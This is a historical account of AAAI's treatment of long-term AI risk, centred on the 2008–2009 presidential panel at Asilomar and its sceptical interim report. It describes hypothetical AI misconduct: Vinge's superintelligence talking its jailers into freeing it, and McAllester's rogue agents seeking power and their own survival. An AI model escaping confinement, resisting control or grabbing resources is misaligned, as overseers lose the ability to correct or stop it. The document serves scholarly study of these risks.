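# AAAI and long-term AI risk, from the 2008–2009 presidential panel to the AIES conference

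## AAAI and the idea of an intelligence explosion before 2008

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the main American learned society for AI researchers. In 2008 its president convened a panel to consider, among other things, whether people might one day lose control of the machines its members were building. The panel reached a sceptical conclusion in 2009. The society's leaders have returned to the question several times since, and their tone changed markedly from 2015. Their judgement matters because they know the research at first hand, though that also gives them a stake in the answer.

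### The society and its means of action

Researchers founded AAAI in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. It had more than 6,000 members by 2009, according to History of Information's *Foundation of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2007 it changed its name but kept its initials. Its president, Alan Mackworth, said that "American" no longer fitted a body whose members and authors came from all over the world (AAAI, 2007).

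AAAI members elect a president-elect, who holds that post for two years, then serves two as president and two more as past president. Early presidents included founders of the field such as Allen Newell, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, was president from 2007 to 2009, according to AAAI's list of past officers. A president who wants to start something has about two years to do it, and the successor may have other interests.

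Most of the society's work consists of running a large annual conference, smaller symposia on single topics, and workshops, and publishing proceedings and a quarterly, *AI Magazine*. Standing committees look after the conferences, symposia and publications. Under AAAI's present bylaws, the president may, with the consent of the other senior officers, set up further committees to study an issue and make recommendations to the elected council. The bylaws also bar AAAI, as a charity, from devoting a substantial part of its activities to influencing legislation and from taking part in election campaigns. It has no authority over laboratories, but it can gather well-known researchers and publish their conclusions.

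### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion was more than forty years old when Horvitz's panel assessed it. In 1951 Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the passage in a timeline of such warnings in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) expected that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, there would be an "explosion" that would end either in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

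The version that everyone cites is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes only a few sentences, and it goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
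4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), gave the intelligence explosion argument its first careful academic treatment. It filled a small gap in the argument by showing why a machine that can design better machines than people can is also able to design a better machine than itself. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design one more intelligent than the best machine people could have designed. People designed this machine, so it can also design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

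Chalmers also separated the premises, which makes it easier to see which one a sceptic might reject. First, there will be human-level AI. Second, if there is human-level AI, there will be AI beyond the human level. Third, if there is AI beyond the human level, there will be superintelligence. These premises hold only in the absence of what he called defeaters, meaning disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. He assumed that intelligence is a single quantity by which different systems can be ranked, and he admitted that someone might reject this.

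The step from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman looks like the weakest in Good's argument. Each machine could build a better one without the improvements adding up to much. If the first redesign brings a gain of 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and the gains keep halving, the machines will keep improving but never get 22% above their starting point. Good needed the gains not to shrink so quickly, and in the widely quoted passage he assumed without argument that they wouldn't. AAAI's leaders made this point in 2015 with an argument from computational complexity.

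Chalmers leaves out the proviso about docility when he quotes the passage, although it sums up the problem of control, which is that people's safety depends on the machine being willing to help them stay safe. Good was in favour of building an ultraintelligent machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He expected it to use vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

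### The singularity, hopeful and fearful

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its popular name, the singularity. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he dates his first printed statement of it to a January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a longer statement presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described a point at which existing models of the world stop working because something more intelligent than people has begun to drive events. He listed four ways of reaching that point: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the human brain. Extrapolating mostly from the growth of computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or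 after 2030.

Vinge thought that Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also did not believe that anyone could keep it confined. He compared it to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge doubted that built-in rules would work either, because rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less capable, and competition would then favour more dangerous models. For the same reason, he thought a legal ban would only ensure that somebody else built one first. He considered human extinction a possible result and was not sure it was the worst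 one.

He allowed that none of it might happen. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most estimates suggested, hardware progress would level off early in the twenty-first century, leaving very fast computers that never woke up.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the term in 2005 with his book *The Singularity is Near*. He emphasized accelerating technology in general, and he forecast human-level AI by 2030 based on estimates of when engineers could emulate an entire human brain. Chalmers reported that most neuroscientists seemed to find such estimates too optimistic.

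The word "singularity" has often also referred to an argument about speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose that computer designers double processing speed every two years, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the total time approaches four years. Physical limits would stop this at some point. Chalmers pointed out that this argument is logically separate from Good's, since a machine can get faster without getting more intelligent, and vice versa.

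By the 2000s, the idea had both hopeful and fearful public versions. Kurzweil promoted the hopeful one, predicting longer lives and great wealth. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had become the best-known voice of the fearful one with his 2000 *Wired* article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) contrasted the two men. They disagreed mainly about what very capable machines would do to people, and much less about whether such machines were coming. Good had recognized in 1959 that an intelligence explosion could turn out well or badly, depending on the aims people gave the machines.

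Superintelligence, in this debate, means a machine intelligence far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers defined it as a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. It does not by definition require superintelligence, though Vinge's story of the jailers is about a mind that outpaces its keepers. Long-term risk is harm expected from AI much more capable than what existed at the time, including loss of control, and near-term risk is harm from systems already in use or close to it. The distinction depends more on capability than on dates, so a risk can move from long-term to near-term sooner than expected.

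### Machine behaviour at AAAI meetings

AAAI meetings had taken up a more modest form of the problem long before 2008. At the 1994 conference, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington presented *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni 1994). The paper started from Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In its examples, machines cause harm by following orders. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves the steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

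Weld and Etzioni's remedy was to give a planning program two kinds of constraint. A plan, which is a sequence of actions, satisfies *dont-disturb(C)* if every instance of the condition C that was true at the start is still true after each action. Because the agent does not have to repair violations that already existed when the user gave the order, doing nothing satisfies every such constraint, so no set of them can contradict itself. The weaker constraint, *restore(C)*, applies only at the end of the plan. For example, an agent may uncompress a file to search it, as long as it compresses the file again afterwards. A *dont-disturb* constraint overrides the user's orders, which in turn override a *restore* constraint.

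The planning program checks each action against the constraints before adding it to the plan. For example, if the rule is that every file must either exist or have a copy on tape, deleting a paper with no copy would break it, so the planner must either archive the paper first or give up on deleting it. The check takes little computation, but Weld and Etzioni warned that ruling out actions could sometimes force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever. Vinge had claimed a year earlier that safe machines would lose out to unsafe ones, and this extra searching is a modest, concrete example of the disadvantage he had in mind.

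The scheme also assumed, unrealistically, that the agent knew everything relevant about its starting point, that nothing else changed the world while it worked, and that every action had a predictable result. Only what the user had thought to write down counted as harm. Weld and Etzioni made almost no progress on the second half of Asimov's law, on harm through inaction, because an agent with a duty to prevent all harm might neglect its work to look for dangers. They acknowledged that they had raised more questions than they had answered, and hoped that others would take them up. One response was Pynadath and Tambe's *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001). Milind Tambe and Etzioni both sat on the 2009 panel.

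In 2005 AAAI devoted a fall symposium to machine ethics. The proceedings (AAAI, 2005) contain nineteen papers, on topics from Asimov's laws and formal logics of duty to a household robot that follows utilitarian principles. In its account of the meeting, AAAI distinguished machine ethics, which concerns how machines behave towards people and each other, from older worries about hacking and privacy. It also claimed that all fear of machine intelligence may stem from the prospect of autonomous machines without any ethical dimension.

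Superintelligence was largely missing from the programme. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), which called for a political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. The organisers rejected it, though they offered him a poster and a short abstract. His reply, *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, is a disappointed author's complaint, but it contains a serious technical objection. All but one of the papers on building ethical machines expressed the ethics in logic. Hibbard argued that an intelligent system learns its model of the world from reward, so what it learned would be liable to override rules written in logic, and the ethics had to go into the rewards instead. He also complained that there was little discussion of mass unemployment at the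 meeting, and that the one paper to discuss Joy's warnings did so only to rebut them. Because learning has since become central to AI, his technical objection has held up better than most of the programme.

Discussion of the topic nevertheless continued within the society. In *Machine Ethics*, an overview in the winter 2007 issue of *AI Magazine*, two of the symposium's editors, Anderson and Anderson (2007), urged AI researchers and ethicists to respect each other's expertise.

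### The mood around 2008

Good's deadline had passed by then with no ultraintelligent machine in sight, and Vinge's window had only just opened. The missed date did not refute the mechanism, but it gave working researchers an easy reason to discount it. Their everyday problems were very different. In his July 2008 presidential address, *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, Horvitz (2008) talked about getting beyond methods that work only when the programmer has fixed in advance everything the system will need to know. A call for papers posted later that year on the blog Moral Machines (2008) described the field's progress more bluntly. It said that more than half a century after Turing there were only "faltering steps" in tasks such as voice and image recognition, and it contrasted the fear of "crazed super-brains" with "toasters that still burn the bread".

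Even Chalmers, a sympathetic academic, shared some of this. He thought the bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat better than even.

The loudest warnings therefore came from elsewhere. Good's paper had made little impression on his colleagues, and Chalmers found that most of the later discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, a small independent organisation. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at the institute described their purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Academic exceptions included the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and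 Douglas Hofstadter, who organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

Horvitz was not attracted to the movement. He told The New York Times in 2009 that technologists were replacing religion, and that some of their ideas resonated with the Rapture. But he had come to feel that the society would sooner or later have to make some sort of statement, given what he called "the rising voice of the technorati" and the number of worried people. In its published charge to his panel, AAAI named Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity and Asimov's laws, and asked the panelists to review and respond to concerns about the loss of human control.

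## The 2008–2009 presidential panel: members, method and conclusions

Horvitz convened the panel for two reasons. The first was the public worry, which he felt the society would have to answer sooner or later. The second came from his programme as president. Horvitz (2024), in *A Moment in Time for AI*, recalled that AI was then beginning to enter real applications. He wanted researchers to build systems that people could trust outside the laboratory, and to take responsibility for those systems' effects on society. Barbara Grosz of Harvard and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, both members of the panel, wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that he intended "a largely field-internal reflection".

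These aims are hard to combine because colleagues can disagree freely among themselves, but a society answering the public usually wants a single message.

### What AAAI asked for

The published charge covered much more than Good and Vinge's ideas. AAAI asked the panel to consider the "nature and timing" of future AI successes, including the prospect of computers that match or surpass people, and what they would mean for society. It asked about economic, legal and ethical questions, and about changes in people's relationships with computers. It also asked what researchers could do in advance to improve the outcome, whether research guidelines would be worthwhile, and whether there was a case for policies constraining autonomous systems' behavior.

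Some of AAAI's wording leaned towards reassurance. It promised a report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", which treats the concerns partly as a state of mind. It also credited Vinge with the idea of an "inevitable march" towards a singularity, although he had explained how the singularity might never happen. Still, AAAI asked the panel to reflect on whether the worries were valid, so the members were free to conclude that they were.

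The requests about timing and guidelines are worth remembering, because the conclusions that the chairs later published contain neither a date nor a guideline.

### The twenty-five members

AAAI lists 25 panelists, including the two chairs, Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University. Most were senior figures in the main branches of the field. Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng worked on machine learning, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso on robots, and Sarit Kraus and Milind Tambe on groups of software agents. Alan Mackworth had been AAAI's president before Horvitz. Michael Wellman and David Parkes also worked in economics, Edwina Rissland in law, and Greg Cooper in medicine. Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist with a background in philosophy and psychology, was the closest to an outsider.

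The chairs fairly described the members as "thoughtful computer scientists", and the panel's main gap was in other kinds of expertise. AAAI recruited no professional economist and nobody whose main work was ethics or law. It also did not invite Vinge, Bostrom or anyone from the Singularity Institute onto the panel, though they were the people best known for arguing that an intelligence explosion was likely. The members noticed part of the problem, and the group on ethics and law recommended that the field engage ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars. In the talk slides *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz (2015) listed the need for expertise from several disciplines among the panel's findings.

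AI researchers were the right people to ask whether the techniques of 2009 could lead to human-level machines. But they had no special advantage in judging the weak step in Good's argument, which is whether each round of improvement yields enough to drive the next. That is a question about returns on research effort, which economists have long studied. AGI-09's *Conference Schedule* (2009), for a small conference on artificial general intelligence, lists a workshop talk by the economist Robin Hanson on the economics of AI, and a talk about how people would earn an income if machines did all the jobs. None of the workshop's named speakers sat on AAAI's panel.

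The members divided into three focus groups. Their titles shifted between AAAI's page about the panel and the chairs' published findings:

| Chair | Title on AAAI's page | Title in the interim report |
|---|---|---|
| David McAllester, Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines | Pace, Concerns, Control |
| Milind Tambe, University of Southern California | Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing | Shorter-Term Challenges |
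| David Waltz, Columbia University | Ethical and Legal Challenges | Ethical and Legal Issues |

The chairs did not explain the changes. Afterward, no group had a title indicating that it would offer guidelines or a view on timing.

### From email to Asilomar, and a report that never came

The members worked by email and telephone for several months, then met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February 2009, while The New York Times put it on 25 February. AAAI's dates are more likely to be right, since AAAI organised the meeting and its dates fell on a weekend.

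AAAI's group photograph names nineteen attendees. The six members missing from it are Etzioni, Grosz, Toru Ishida, Kraus, Mackworth and Stone. Etzioni, one of the few panelists who had published on how to stop software from doing harm while following instructions, may well have contributed by email.

The discussions stayed private until July, when members presented them at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. IJCAI's programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), gives them an hour on the afternoon of Wednesday 15 July. Horvitz and Selman moderated, and the six listed speakers were Mitchell, Parkes, Rissland, Tambe, Waltz and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University. Of the three group chairs, only McAllester, whose group had dealt with loss of control, was not among them.

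Press coverage followed within days, and in August the two chairs published their findings in a document of only a few pages. They called it an interim report and said the final report had "not yet been issued".

The panel seems never to have published a final report. An academic anthology reprinted the interim report in 2012 and kept AAAI's sentence about the missing final version, but this is weak evidence because editors often leave old wording alone. The participants' later references are better evidence. In 2018 Grosz and Stone sent readers who wanted the findings to AAAI's page about the panel, and Horvitz cited the same page in 2024. The only documents by the panel on that page are the interim report and the slides from Pasadena. The surviving record of the panel's conclusions is therefore mostly a summary by its two chairs, with no indication of whether the other 23 members approved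 the wording.

### The model of 1975

Leading biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for moving genetic material from one organism to another. Worried about biological hazards, they had halted certain experiments, and the meeting led to guidelines that allowed the research to continue. Paul Berg, who organised the meeting, told The New York Times in 2009 that scientists should engage the public early. He said that if they wait until the sides are entrenched, as happened with genetically modified food, people talk past each other.

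In AAAI's interim report, Horvitz and Selman wrote that they shared the goal of social responsibility among scientists with the biologists at the 1975 Asilomar meeting, and hoped to write a report as crisp and digestible as theirs. They wrote that the symbolism went no further, and that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it was a "fabulous place" for reflection. In 2024, however, Horvitz gave the symbolic connection as the reason for the choice.

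The chairs based the contrast on speed. The biologists had urgently needed to deal with a sudden new ability, and they met soon after a moratorium. AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers were openly disappointed with the pace. Horvitz and Selman also listed some developments that weakened the contrast. AI methods were improving, companies were fielding them faster and on a larger scale, people were relying more on automation, and toolkits were giving advanced methods to developers outside the research community. Some panelists thought that it was non-experts who felt the sense of urgency. The chairs cited Kurzweil's book and the forthcoming film based on it as examples of what was encouraging that feeling.

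Another difference, which the chairs did not mention, was that the biologists knew which experiments worried them, so they could stop those experiments and write conditions for resuming them. In 2009 it would have been hard to name any AI experiment that might set off an intelligence explosion. Horvitz did suggest to The New York Times that some research might take place in a high-security laboratory, which is close to the biologists' way of thinking, but the interim report does not include that suggestion.

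In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from some years later, Selman summarized the general feeling at the 2009 meeting that the field needed careful study but there was no great urgency to act. The panelists felt that the warnings, which had come from outside AI, were too alarmist and perhaps overhyped.

### McAllester's group: explosion, singularity and loss of control

McAllester's group examined popular expectations and fears about where AI would eventually lead. The chairs presented these as the concerns of lay people, spread by decades of science fiction. They described a utopian extreme, best captured by Kurzweil, and a catastrophic one, fed by novels and films about robots that escape human control. They said both frightened people because both implied radical change, often through losing control of the machines.

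The interim report leaves out where the worry about long-term AI risk started. Turing had voiced it in 1951, and AAAI's own charge to the panel had mentioned Good and Vinge. The report uses the phrase "intelligence explosion" without mentioning either Good or Vinge, and someone who read only that document might well think the idea came from films.

The group reviewed both earlier writing on an intelligence explosion and research on principles to govern how autonomous systems behave. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) described these principles as modern, more formal versions of Asimov's laws, a description that fits Weld and Etzioni's constraints well.

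The review led to the panel's best-known conclusion, "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The New York Times reported from its interviews that the researchers generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might spring up spontaneously from the Internet. Vinge had proposed the latter, listing networks that "wake up" as one of his four routes to the singularity. But ruling out an accidental mind on the Internet does not affect Good's argument, which is about a machine that people build on purpose.

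Despite their scepticism, the members agreed that more research would be valuable on methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a program means showing that it will keep to a specification. Weld and Etzioni's planner could do this only because it had perfect knowledge of its small world. A system in the open world lacks such knowledge.

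In 2014, Horvitz said researchers still needed to apply theorem proving, decision theory and program verification to machines that face unforeseen situations. They also needed to find out whether a system could recognise that it did not know enough to act, and ask a person for help. He thought progress on this would be relevant to the loss of control. Grosz likewise reported that the panel had found a need to better understand specification, robustness and control.

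Some panelists also wanted to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different classes of accelerating intelligence. The chairs expected such work to show how likely each variant was and what risks it carried. Distinguishing the classes would help because Solomonoff's argument about speed and Good's argument about design need separate estimates.

The group also proposed telling people outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It wanted to educate the public about how AI could improve human life and to direct attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on. The reassurance is hard to reconcile with the group's call for research. If technical work was still needed to learn how likely an intelligence explosion was, the group was proposing to tell the public it was unlikely before that work had been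 done.

### Tambe's group: privacy, shared control and criminal AI

Tambe's group looked for what the chairs called "rough edges", nearer-term areas, such as privacy, where AI research might cause friction with society. The members hoped that AI could help, through methods that let organisations personalise their services while protecting the people whose data they use. Mitchell seems to have left Asilomar most concerned about privacy. He told The New York Times that he had arrived thinking Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off. He left wanting to be more outspoken, above all about the vast amounts of data that organisations were collecting on people's lives.

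The group also recommended more research on how people and machines work together. It wanted systems whose strengths complement those of their users, and smooth transitions between automated reasoning and human control. That requires machines that can explain their reasoning, their goals and how uncertain they are. In 2014 Horvitz illustrated the danger of a bad handover with China Airlines flight 006. On that 1985 flight, the autopilot had been compensating for a failed engine, which hid how much trouble the aircraft was in. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the Boeing 747 rolled over and dived thousands of metres before the crew recovered.

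This research is also relevant to long-term risk, although the chairs classed it as a shorter-term challenge. People who cannot tell what a system is trying to do, or cannot take over from it in time, have already lost some control of it, even if the system is not very intelligent.

The group imagined criminals using malware that would learn about a person or an organisation over a long period, from more and more sources, and then secretly take costly actions. The chairs knew of no such attack but still advised researchers to work on security, cryptography, user modelling and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Horvitz later called the threat "criminal AI". According to The New York Times, the panelists also asked what a criminal could do with a speech synthesiser that passed for a human.

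The panel recommended preparing early for criminal use of AI, but for radical outcomes such as loss of control it recommended reassurance alongside some general research, even though both harms were hypothetical in 2009. One defence of this difference is that criminals already exist and already write malware, so the predicted crimes require only better tools, whereas an intelligence explosion requires a kind of machine that nobody had built. That supports giving the two risks different probabilities, but it does not show that only one of them merits preparation.

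The interim report does not mention employment, even though AAAI had asked the panel about socioeconomic issues. The New York Times reported that the meeting had discussed threats to jobs from self-driving cars, software assistants and household robots.

### Waltz's group: liability and machines that feign emotion

Waltz's group considered systems that might one day make high-stakes decisions, or advise people on them, such as choosing a medical treatment or a target for a weapon. Its main legal example was liability when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody foresaw. Negligence usually depends on whether someone should have foreseen the harm and taken care to prevent it. When a system learns and makes its own decisions, the maker, the owner and the user may each reasonably claim that they could not have known. The group asked whether existing law could handle such cases, but the chairs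 did not record an answer.

The interim report is milder on weapons than the panel's discussion seems to have been. It mentions them only as an example of a high-stakes decision, but The New York Times reported that the researchers agreed robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would.

The group also discussed machines that look or behave like people, and asked what follows when a system appears to care for someone but has no such feelings. Horvitz had recently demonstrated such a program, which questioned patients about their symptoms. When a mother said that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A physician told Horvitz afterwards that this was a great idea, because he had no time to offer sympathy himself. His remark shows why the question is difficult, since patients may get no sympathy at all without the false sympathy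 of a machine.

The members recommended deeper research in these areas, with help from the disciplines that the panel lacked.

### How well the panel supported its scepticism

The interim report gives very little argument for its central conclusion. The closest it comes is a remark that progress in AI had been gradual and rather disappointing, which the chairs made to explain why 2009 was unlike 1975. They also associated the radical views with futurists and novelists, which may explain why researchers distrusted those views but is not evidence against them. The chairs mentioned a "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" and recommended sharing it, but did not include it in the report.

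Even at its strongest, the argument from slow progress bears mainly on Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI, and on when. It has much less bearing on what would happen afterwards, since a field could advance gradually for decades and still speed up once machines were doing the research. The same fact could have supported a better argument, one that counts directly against Good's runaway process. If thousands of able researchers had made only modest headway, improvements in AI may be hard to find and get harder, in which case a machine researcher would face the same difficulty. The chairs did not make this argument, and the evidence they gave was not enough to test it.

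The panelists did not state their conclusion in a form that later events could clearly confirm or refute. They gave no probabilities or dates and reported no vote. "Low likelihood" might mean one chance in ten or one in a million, by 2030 or ever. The difference matters because a society might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe but spend heavily on a one-in-a-hundred chance. Doubt about a "coming" singularity could mean doubt that it was near, and doubt about "large-scale" loss of control does not rule out smaller failures. Some panelists also wanted a better definition of what the panel was calling unlikely.

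There was also less agreement than the word "overall" might suggest. Grosz's slides list, among the panel's findings, differences of opinion within the AI community about disruption, loss of control, and dystopian and utopian futures. They also mention technical surprises that might cause a jump in capabilities, with deep learning as the example. The interim report includes neither point, and the second fits poorly with "graceful" progress. Grosz was speaking in 2015, after deep learning had surprised people, so she may have chosen the example in hindsight.

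A panel of volunteers could not have settled these questions in a year, and any estimates it produced would have been guesses. But the public would have learned more about expert opinion from a table of 25 anonymous estimates than from the word "skepticism", and would have seen how much the members disagreed.

### McAllester's chain reaction

At least one member, McAllester, who chaired the group that had studied the question, was far from sceptical. Lance Fortnow (2009), a theoretical computer scientist, discussed the singularity with him and published McAllester's views on the blog Computational Complexity on 31 July, shortly before the interim report came out. McAllester would not commit to a date, but he said the singularity could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually.

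McAllester expected two milestones. One was "operational sentience", when people can converse easily with computers. He expected people to notice it first in useful automated help systems, and later in computers that were fun to talk to. The other was the "AI chain reaction", in which a computer improves itself and the improved computer then does the same. He thought computers would need the chain reaction before they could do everything that humans can do.

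In the usual order, which Good and Chalmers follow, people first build a machine that equals or surpasses them, and runaway improvement follows. In McAllester's version, the process begins in a machine that still falls short of people in some ways, and carries it past them. If he was right, the decisive step would come before human-level AI, so it was little comfort that human-level AI seemed far off in 2009. A nuclear chain reaction dies out unless each generation of fissions sets off at least as many in the next, and the name suggests that self-improvement would have to sustain itself in a similar way. Fortnow's short account contains no argument from McAllester that it would.

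McAllester assumed that humans are just fancy computers. Fortnow disagreed, believing that people have a self-awareness and a kind of reasoning beyond any machine. "We are more than Turing machines," he wrote, referring to the standard mathematical model of what a computer can do. He therefore expected no singularity. He offered no argument for his view, and several of his readers asked for one. Even if he was right about human thought, his conclusion would not follow, because Good's argument requires machines that are better than people at designing machines, whether or not they are self-aware.

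One reader of the blog offered a more rigorous argument. If a Turing machine A can build a machine B, then A can also simulate B step by step, so B can solve no problem that A can't. If intelligence is defined by which problems a machine can solve, no machine can build one more intelligent than itself, and an intelligence explosion is impossible. But the same reader noted that the simulation may take far too long to be useful, and that people already build computers that do in seconds what no human could finish in a lifetime. Once the definition includes a time limit, one can imagine an endless series of computers, each a million times faster than the last and too laborious for any but its immediate predecessor to build. The reader concluded that one could prove the matter either way, which shows why some panelists had asked for a better definition.

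McAllester chaired a group that reported overall scepticism, yet his stated view plainly conflicts with the chairs' summary on whether an intelligence explosion would ever happen, and the interim report does not mention his view. "Overall" scepticism allows for a dissenting minority, and a chair has to report what the members think. The disagreement may also have been narrower than it looks. Fortnow did not quote McAllester on whether the chain reaction would be dangerous or whether people would lose control, and a person can be certain of a singularity without fearing it.

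He did address the danger later. In *AI Safety*, lecture slides from the autumn of 2024, McAllester (2024) argued that AI agents with lasting goals of their own are inevitable because people will benefit from using them. He expected that companies would eventually make more money with an AI in charge and that armies would fight better under AI generals. Such agents could go "rogue", for instance by pursuing an interpretation of a goal that nobody had intended. He proposed a law restricting artificial general intelligence to personal servants, each carrying out one person's requests within the law. He raised the objection that a servant might seek money, power and its own survival as means to almost any end, but answered that its master would want it to have them for the same reasons. He judged the leading models of 2024 safe because they followed one instruction at a time and had no lasting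 goals.

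## Reception of the panel and its successor, the One Hundred Year Study

McAllester's prediction appeared on a blog about theoretical computer science, but a far larger audience learned of the panel from a New York Times story by John Markoff. The story ran on 25 July 2009, six days before Fortnow's post and shortly before the chairs published their interim report. Its headline, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", gave the impression that the panelists feared an outcome they considered unlikely.

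### Markoff's story and the interim report

Markoff began by describing scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. In August the chairs proposed no limits and wrote that researchers were disappointed with the pace of progress. The debate Markoff described did have a basis in AAAI's charge to the panel, which had raised the question of constraints.

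The rest of the story was calmer. The scientists agreed that they were "a long way from Hal", the computer that takes over a spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They worried more about nearer-term problems, most of which the chairs also covered in August.

The scientists gave an example that the interim report left out. Some computer worms and viruses defy every attempt to exterminate them, and Markoff wrote that they could be said to have reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence. Like cockroaches, they are hard to get rid of without being clever. A worm that spreads faster than people can delete it is out of their control. This does not contradict the panel, which doubted that people would lose control of *intelligent* systems on a large scale, but it shows that software can escape control long before it is intelligent enough to plan an escape.

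Markoff also reported that the Asilomar meeting had changed Tom Mitchell's thinking. Mitchell seems to have changed his mind about researchers' responsibility to the public, and perhaps not about superintelligence at all. Markoff put the word "But" between Mitchell's early doubts about Joy and Kurzweil and his later wish to speak out, which makes it sound as if Mitchell left thinking that the two men might be right, though the words Markoff quoted do not show that.

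Horvitz's best-known line in the story compared technologists' ideas with the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. The comparison may explain why people believe in a singularity, but it has no bearing on whether they are right. It fits Kurzweil's hopeful version of the singularity better than Vinge's. Horvitz said something new had happened "in the past five to eight years", which describes the popular movement but not the much older argument behind it.

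Paul Berg's advice to engage the public early was hard for AAAI to follow. It did speak early, but unlike the biologists of 1975, it had no specific experiments to discuss and could only reassure the public.

### Critics of the panel's comfort

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence did not notice the interim report until 2010. One of them wondered on an internet forum how they had all missed it, and complained of finding nothing from the panel that justified its comfort.

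The chairs could have replied that an interim summary has no room for arguments and that the final report would supply them, but this reply became less convincing as years passed without a final report. A better reply was that people who predict something that has never happened must give an argument for it, and a sceptic who finds the argument weak has good enough reason to withhold belief. But the panel wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and a claim about probability needs its own supporting reasons.

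*Singularity Hypotheses*, the anthology that reprinted AAAI's interim report in 2012, followed it with two short comments. In one, the AI researcher Itamar Arel said he thought the panel's findings reflected the field's disappointment. After half a century, researchers had built chess programs and self-driving cars, but nothing close to human-level intelligence. While they waited for a breakthrough, he argued, they could hardly avoid thinking of AI in terms of the narrow systems they had. He believed a breakthrough might come fairly soon, most likely inspired by neuroscience. His example of a promising method was deep learning, which Grosz listed three years later as a technical surprise.

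Arel proposed assuming that human-level machines were plausible. He then asked how much time people would have before they could no longer control how such machines evolved, and whether anyone could keep the technology away from adversaries. He also asked how machines would behave if their intelligence equalled people's without resembling it, and whether people could prevent a catastrophe if their interests clashed with the machines'. He admitted that nobody could yet answer these questions fully, but warned that simply dismissing the scenarios might one day prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

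"Dismissing" is a little unfair to the panel, which had recommended research on verifying complex systems and on defining an intelligence explosion. The panelists could also have objected that people can keep an open mind about a scenario without knowing how much effort to spend on it. Arel was more persuasive about where the scepticism came from. If the panelists were judging the future by their recent disappointments, their judgement would change with the next successes, even without a new argument about control.

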